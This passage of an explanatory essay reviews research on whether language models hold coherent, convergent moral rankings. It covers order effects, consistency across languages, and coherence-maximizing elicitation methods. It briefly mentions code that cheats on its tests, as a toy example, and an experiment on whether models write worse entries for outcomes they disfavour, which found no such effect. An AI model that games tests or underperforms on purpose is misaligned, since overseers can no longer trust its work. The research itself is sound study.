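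If realism is false, Forethought thinks convergence is much less likely, because too many questions have no answer independent of the person reflecting. Two people who both become classical utilitarians, and so want as much happiness as possible, still have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences contain the most of it, and what kinds of minds produce it most efficiently. The idealization adds further choices, such as how much weight to give initial intuitions and how far to move from them. Shared human nature narrows the options, but Forethought compares relying on it to expecting two people to pick the same needle from an astronomical haystack.

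That argument is convincing about complete agreement but less informative about partial agreement, because Forethought assumes that the best futures are a very narrow target, so a small difference in values can mean losing most of what is at stake. Two utilitarians who disagree about the ideal experience would still give the same verdict on torture, theft and nearly everything else people face today, so their value systems are almost the same when measured by the share of cases on which they differ.

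Forethought also considers it more likely that almost nobody would converge, or that many kinds of minds would, than that humans would converge with each other but not with aliens or AIs, a common middle position that it doubts. If human nature is too weak to settle the open questions, people could converge only through something outside it, such as unusually strong arguments or the nature of experience itself, and that would probably affect other minds too. This conclusion is plausible for exact agreement about the best possible future, but human nature alone could still produce rougher agreement, as the similar ordering of trolley verdicts across 42 countries suggests.

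Forethought is more hopeful about compromise between people whose values remain different. If most people want a future close to common-sense ideals and a minority wants the most happiness possible, the majority could have our galaxy and the minority the others, and both would get nearly everything they want. Compromise is harder when people want the same resources for different purposes, even if their values are otherwise alike. For example, two religious groups that care most about worshipping different gods may have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist.

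## What language models trained on human judgments show

A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, much of which contains moral judgments, such as advice columns, court rulings, sermons, novels and online arguments. This text cannot cover every case a user might ask about, so the model has to extend those judgments to new cases, as Anna had to do with the loop. Several companies have separately trained models on text that largely overlaps, so researchers can compare how different models extend nearly the same judgments.

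If a model's answers fit no ranking, the model has not extended the human judgments it was trained on into one value system. If they do fit a ranking, researchers can check whether other models' answers fit the same one. Fine-tuning, in which companies train their models further to answer in the ways they want, complicates this comparison.

### Whether one model follows one ranking

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, gave five models a version of the task that Regenwetter and colleagues had given to 28 people. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. Each question described two wrongs, in one sentence each, and asked which was morally worse. Each wrong broke one of seven principles, which concerned physical harm, emotional harm, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

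Comparing every principle with every other takes 21 questions. The researchers wrote six versions of this set, ranging from very serious wrongs to minor ones, and asked each version twice, reversing the order of the two wrongs the second time. This produced 12 sets of answers per model, or 60 in total.

Researchers have to ask people the same question many times to estimate how likely each answer is. A language model calculates a probability for everything it might write next, so Wasson and colleagues could read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" directly.

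A single ranking fitted the answers in 36 of the 60 sets when the model had to favour the higher-ranked wrong at least half the time, but in only 8 sets when it had to do so at least 90% of the time. Thirteen sets fitted the random utility model, which lets the ranking change from one choice to the next. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, with 10 of its 12 sets passing the 50% test and 6 passing the 90% test. DeepSeek passed the 50% test in 9 sets and the 90% test in none.

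These answers are far from random. If each of the 21 comparisons were equally likely to go either way, only about one set of answers in 416 would fit a ranking (5,040 of 2,097,152 possible patterns). But the rankings depended heavily on which wrong was presented first. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and level of seriousness, reversing the order changed the ranking or the way the answers failed to fit one. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm fell from the worst wrong to the second least bad.

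A strong bias towards the first option could even help a model pass. If the questions always listed the principles in the same order, a model that always answered "1" would produce a perfect ranking, and reversing the order would reverse the ranking.

Researchers often deal with such effects by averaging a model's answers, but averaging can create a ranking that the model never followed. Suppose a model gives these answers about three wrongs, A, B and C:

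| | Chance of judging A worse than B | Chance of judging B worse than C | Chance of judging A worse than C | Ranking, worst first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 90% | 40% | 60% | A, C, B |
| Second set | 40% | 90% | 60% | B, A, C |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 60% | A, B, C |

Wasson and colleagues found the same thing. The average answers of four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and the random utility model, but the averaged rankings matched none of the individual sets. Gemini's averages fitted the random utility model although none of its 12 sets did. Studies of people also average across items (Wasson and colleagues cite Regenwetter's as an example), so some of the order in the human results may come from averaging.

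In another respect, the models faced a stricter test than the people did. Statistical tests on people allow for violations small enough to be due to chance, but the models' probabilities are exact, so even a tiny violation makes a set fail.

The researchers also ran all five models without the reasoning that many current models do before they answer. They leave open whether reasoning would make the answers more consistent. They collected the data between January and April 2026, and companies have released stronger models since.

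Telling a model which moral theory to follow does not guarantee consistency. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked three small models to answer as a deontologist (who judges acts by rules), a utilitarian, or a virtue ethicist (who judges acts by the character they express). Each model answered three differently framed questions about the same scenario. Human annotators and a Gemini-based program translated the answers into formal statements about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden, and the researchers checked each pair of answers for contradictions. The share of contradictory pairs ranged from almost none to 78%, depending on the theory and scenario. There were only three pairs per scenario. The questions also raised slightly different moral tensions, so some of the contradictions may be reasonable responses to different questions.

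### Tests that find more coherent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then fitted a model in which the value of each outcome *x* varies around an average *μ*(*x*) with variance *σ*²(*x*):

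P(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*))].

The function Φ converts the number in brackets into a probability. If two outcomes have the same average value, the number is 0 and the model chooses each half the time. If their averages differ by 1 and each has a variance of 0.5, the number is 1 and the model chooses the one with the higher average about 84% of the time.

Larger models had more definite preferences, and in the largest, fewer than 1% of triples formed a circle, compared with the 25% that random answers would produce. This result is closer to Wasson and colleagues' than it looks, because seven principles form 35 triples and a single circle is enough to rule out a ranking. Even if only 1% of triples were circular, up to 35% of sets could fail, close to the 40% that did. Many of the 500 outcomes also differ so much in importance that they are easy to rank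 consistently.

Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over both orders of the options, so a model that always chose the first option would look indifferent between the two, even though its answers contradicted each other. But they found that larger models answered more consistently when the same comparison appeared in different forms, so this problem should shrink as models grow.

Results for more recent models are similar. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) applied the same method to seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.6 Plus. The models chose between policies, or between saving various numbers of people of different religions or nationalities, or of animals of different species. The fitted rankings correctly predicted 94% of the choices the researchers had held back.

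Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether these rankings affected anything else the models did. They asked each model to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Language models acting as blind judges compared entries written for an outcome near the top of the model's ranking with entries for one near the bottom. The entries for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

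The models could have done better work, since entries written after an explicit appeal for effort won 77% of the time. They also responded to some consequences. When winning would fund something generically harmful, their entries beat those with no stated consequence only 40.5% of the time. The rankings may still reflect real preferences, since someone can care which charity receives a prize and still write equally well for either. But the experiment shows that a ranking fitted to one kind of question may not govern other behaviour. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) likewise found that preferences inferred from models' choices under uncertainty described their actions much better than the preferences the models stated.

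A value system may also need to express how much better one option is than another. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with prices. If a model estimates that a person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also estimate that she would pay $10 to exchange the second for the first. The paper concludes that no single function can faithfully summarize such answers. The questions were not about morality, but the results show that a model can order options sensibly without a consistent scale for the differences in value between them.

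### Whether separately trained models agree

Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models' preferences resemble each other more than smaller models' do. Some of this increase may come from larger models answering more consistently. Two models with the same underlying ranking will appear to differ if both answer erratically, and they will look more alike as their errors shrink, even if neither ranking has changed.

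The models' averaged rankings in Wasson and colleagues' study were very similar. GPT-5.2's and Gemini's were identical, Grok's differed from theirs on only 2 of the 21 pairs, and DeepSeek's fell in between. All four put physical harm first and disloyalty last, as most people did in the study by Regenwetter and colleagues. But these averaged rankings matched no individual set. In every version of the questions, people had rated the examples of physical harm as more serious than the examples of disloyalty, so the models may have agreed about how bad the examples were rather than about which principle matters more.

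Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, compared models using GARP, a test of whether a series of choices could come from maximizing one ranking. He asked 39 models how far they agreed, from 0 to 5, with five claims. One was that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings, and another was that it is acceptable to risk harming a few people to save many. In each of 161 rounds, a model had to pick one of 100 combinations of answers. Because the combinations had to satisfy a constraint, which changed each round, moving one answer closer to the model's ideal could mean moving another further away.

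The lists were incomplete, so even a perfectly consistent model might violate GARP because its preferred combination was missing. Seror therefore compared each model with simulated choices made at random from the same lists. Seven of the 39 models were more consistent than at least 95% of the simulations. About two would do that well by luck, so some models probably have something like a stable ranking, but the test provides little evidence that most of them do.

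To compare the seven models, Seror mixed some of their answers together 500 times, each time sorting the models into types so that the answers within each type satisfied GARP. Depending on the pair, two models ended up in the same type 24% to 48% of the time, with an average of 30%. He interprets this as a shared core with meaningful variation. The figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often unrelated models would end up together. The seven models' estimated ideal answers ranged from 2.2 to 3.06, and most were close to the middle of the scale. Two models that both avoid taking sides will look alike even if they would disagree when forced to choose. The seven included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, which are old by late-2026 standards.

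### One model in six languages

A single model can also give different moral judgments of the same case in different languages. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Some of the moral questions were the same cases translated into each language, and a model's answers to them often differed between languages. The paper also checked the translations and found that they largely preserved the meaning.

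On another set of questions, they compared the models' answers with the majority judgments of speakers of each language. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. If the models were adopting the values of each language's speakers, the scores should have been more alike. The low scores may partly reflect the models' weaker skills in those languages.

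The explanations varied less than the verdicts. Farid and colleagues had one model explain its answers and another classify the moral theories in those explanations. Utilitarian reasoning was the most common in every language except Hindi, where the explanations appealed more often to duties. The considerations that predicted the models' verdicts also changed with the language. For example, a model was less likely to permit an act in English if the description used words about loyalty, but more likely to permit it in Hindi.

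So a model can give similar kinds of reasons in different languages and still reach different verdicts. Similarly, Anna could accept both that numbers matter and that it is wrong to use people without having settled what to do when the two conflict.

### Shared text and similar fine-tuning

Seror suggests that models may agree because of regularities in their training text and not because of ethical reasoning. Their agreement would then not be independent evidence of moral truth. Suppose people's writings support two equally coherent ways of extending their judgments, and 60% of the relevant passages favour the first. If ten independent judges each had a 60% chance of choosing the first, all ten would agree less than 1% of the time, so unanimity would be surprising. But ten models that each adopted the more common view in the same text would always agree, even though the other view was equally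 coherent.

Language models can help show how many value systems fit the same judgments only if they share those judgments. But nearly all of them are also the same general type of network, and companies train them in similar ways. Their agreement may reflect what this way of learning favours, just as a strong demand for systematic theories made simulated people converge. A different way of learning from the same text might favour another extension of those judgments.

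Fine-tuning may also remove differences that the training text contains. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, cite evidence that models reflect the values of different countries better before fine-tuning than after. They add that standard fine-tuning tends to select one perspective when the people providing feedback disagree. If companies reward similar answers, their models may agree on a question that the training text did not settle.

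Simple copying is a less likely explanation. Farid and colleagues traced more than 26,000 responses to training text and found that only about 3% of the content matched it word for word. The models had apparently learned general patterns, but if they learned the same patterns from the same text, they are no more independent than if they had memorized it.

Disagreement between such similar systems is therefore more informative than agreement. When a model judges the same case differently in two languages, its architecture and fine-tuning are the same both times, so neither the human record nor the training method has settled the case. Disagreements between models from separate companies are weaker evidence, because differences in fine-tuning may explain them.

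### Choosing labels that predict each other

Researchers can also search a model directly for a coherent set of judgments. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for this called internal coherence maximization. It starts with unlabelled statements and a model that has had no fine-tuning, and looks for the true-or-false labels that fit together best according to the model.

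The method scores a set of labels *D* in two ways. Mutual predictability measures how easily the model can guess each label from all the others. If *x*ᵢ is a statement and *y*ᵢ its label, then

*P*(*D*) = Σ log P(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ and all the other labelled statements).

Logical consistency is a penalty *I*(*D*) for pairs of labels that contradict each other, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The overall score is

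*U*(*D*) = *α* · *P*(*D*) − *I*(*D*),

where *α* is the weight on mutual predictability, usually between 20 and 50. Without the penalty, the method can cheat by giving every statement the same label, which makes each label easy to guess.

No computer could check every set of labels for a long list, so the method searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few statements, typically eight.
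2. It picks a statement, often one that is logically connected to those it has already labelled, and gives it the label the model considers most likely given the rest.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries every consistent way to label the pair and keeps the one with the highest score.
4. It accepts the change if the overall score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes accepts the change anyway, but less and less often as the search goes on.
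5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, and can go back and relabel earlier statements.

Accepting some bad changes early keeps the search from getting stuck on the first tolerable set of labels. With Wen and colleagues' settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step but only about a 2% chance at the thousandth.

Wen and colleagues give a small example with four statements: honesty is more harmless than lying, lying is more harmless than honesty, writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests that check it, and cheating on the tests is more harmless than writing correct code. There are 16 ways to label the statements true or false, and only four are consistent. The table adds invented probabilities to show how the method chooses between these four. It omits the weight *α*.

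| More harmless options | Probability of each label given the other three | Mutual predictability |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty and correct code | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| Lying and cheating | 0.6 | −2.0 |
| Honesty and cheating | 0.2 | −6.4 |
| Lying and correct code | 0.2 | −6.4 |

The last two rows score badly because their labels follow no common pattern. The first two are both coherent, and the second reverses the first, like the reading of Anna on which she always chooses what she values less. Coherence alone doesn't separate these two. The first scores higher because the model has learned from human writing how people use the word "harmless".

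### How well the labels match human judgments

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied the method to moral judgments with four open models. On about 2,000 everyday judgments, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, the labels matched people's answers at least 81% of the time for every model. The fine-tuned chat versions matched people's answers less often when asked directly.

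The models also labeled four groups of questions from ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios. Agreement with people was highest on common-sense judgments about whether an act was clearly wrong, where the labels from one small model, Mistral 7B, matched people's 96% of the time. On questions about duties and justice, agreement was about 80% for the smaller Llama model and 94% for the larger one. Agreement was lowest on the utilitarian questions, at 60% for the smaller Llama and 82% for the larger.

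Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the low utilitarian scores to the difficulty of weighing consequences, but their example suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the options are close. The example compares two afternoons playing hide-and-seek with a younger brother, one in which he giggled whenever he was caught and one in which he got tired enough to nap. Deciding which was more pleasant involves little moral weighing.

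These results show that coherence and a model's background knowledge can recover many judgments that people already share. They show much less about cases people have not settled. ETHICS excludes ambiguous scenarios and keeps those on which labellers largely agreed, for example four out of five. Both collections had also been public for years, so the models may have seen some of the answers in training.

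Another result in the paper is even weaker evidence. The researchers tested whether models would affirm 38 human rights for each of 213 groups of people. The error rate was 4.1% with the method, compared with 12% for the original models and 10% for the chat versions. But a model that answered "true" to every statement would make no errors on this test, and mutual predictability favours giving every statement the same label.

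### Whether one coherent labelling dominates

If the search always ended with the same labels, one coherent system might fit the human record better than its rivals. Wen and colleagues provide some evidence for this. When they started the search with labels that were all wrong on questions about common misconceptions, the final accuracy fell only moderately. But these questions are factual, and people's writings on them contain many different errors and often only one well-supported answer. If people divide into two organized camps on a moral question, there could be two sets of labels that are each highly predictable.

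*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains why a single winner can be misleading. The paper treats the search as related to reflective equilibrium and defines coherence as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a whole set of answers, so coherence depends on what the model has already learned. In the paper's example, a model has to answer which sauce people use for burgers and which for fries. It gives mayonnaise for both a probability of 30%. The other 70% is split equally between four combinations, with mustard or something else on the burger and ketchup or something else on the fries.

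Mayonnaise for both is the most coherent pair, with 30% against 17.5% for each of the others, but mayonnaise is the least popular answer to each question separately. Mustard and "something else" each have 35% for burgers, and ketchup and "something else" each have 35% for fries. The search then exaggerates the winner's lead. Raising every probability to the fourth power before choosing, as a moderately strict search might, increases the share of mayonnaise for both from 30% to 68%. A stricter search would choose it almost every time, so someone who saw only the result might conclude that there was no serious alternative.

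The rule the method selects may also differ from the one the researcher wanted. Wen and colleagues made up a rule that poems are better if they mention the sun. Their method did no better than chance at labelling poems this way, even though the rule is coherent, because nothing in the model's training connects good poetry with the sun.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found that related methods tend to pick out whatever feature is most prominent to the model. They tested the methods on politicians' statements, which could be sorted by accuracy or by political leaning. Most methods sorted them by leaning, even when instructed to sort by accuracy.

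Canavan and colleagues also mixed solutions to maths problems with political claims about what ought to be done. They wanted the methods to be confident about the maths and unsure about the politics, but many were at least as confident about the politics. One method repeatedly feeds a model's own labels back to it as examples. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues had found its labels about as accurate as those from internal coherence maximization. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that this method labelled all the politically liberal answers as correct. Conservatives also have a connected set of views, so coherence alone does not explain the result. The model probably settled on the liberal labels because those answers were more familiar to it as correct ones.

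Mahbub and colleagues tested whether they could find other coherent labellings in the same model. They ran internal coherence maximization separately for American Democrats, Republicans and Independents, and for people in various countries, telling the model whose views to represent. The method chose labels for some survey questions, and the model used them as examples when predicting the group's answers to others. Its predictions for the American groups were 81.9% accurate, compared with 81.0% when the examples were the groups' real majority answers. For the countries, the figures were 71.7% and 71.2%.

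Coherence itself improved the predictions. A coherent set of labels for a group's values helped predict answers to new questions even when some of the labels were wrong. The researchers also made sets that were equally accurate but less coherent, and predictions based on those were about eight points worse.

The method worked less well for some groups. Compared with simply asking the model to answer as a member of the group, it did not significantly improve predictions for Independents, Nigeria or Russia, and it made predictions for Brazil worse. Independents hold varied views, so perhaps no single coherent labelling represents them. The model may also have learned too little about some countries.

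One model can therefore produce different coherent labellings from the same training text, depending on a few words about whose views to represent. This counts against a single dominant labelling. But the groups start from different judgments, so their labellings do not show how many ways one group's views can be extended. Mahbub and colleagues' method could help to answer that. It runs each search from several random starting points and keeps only the highest-scoring labels. If the discarded labels scored almost as well but gave different verdicts, they would form a Rashomon set for that group, and the disagreements within the set would show which verdicts the group's shared judgments do not settle.
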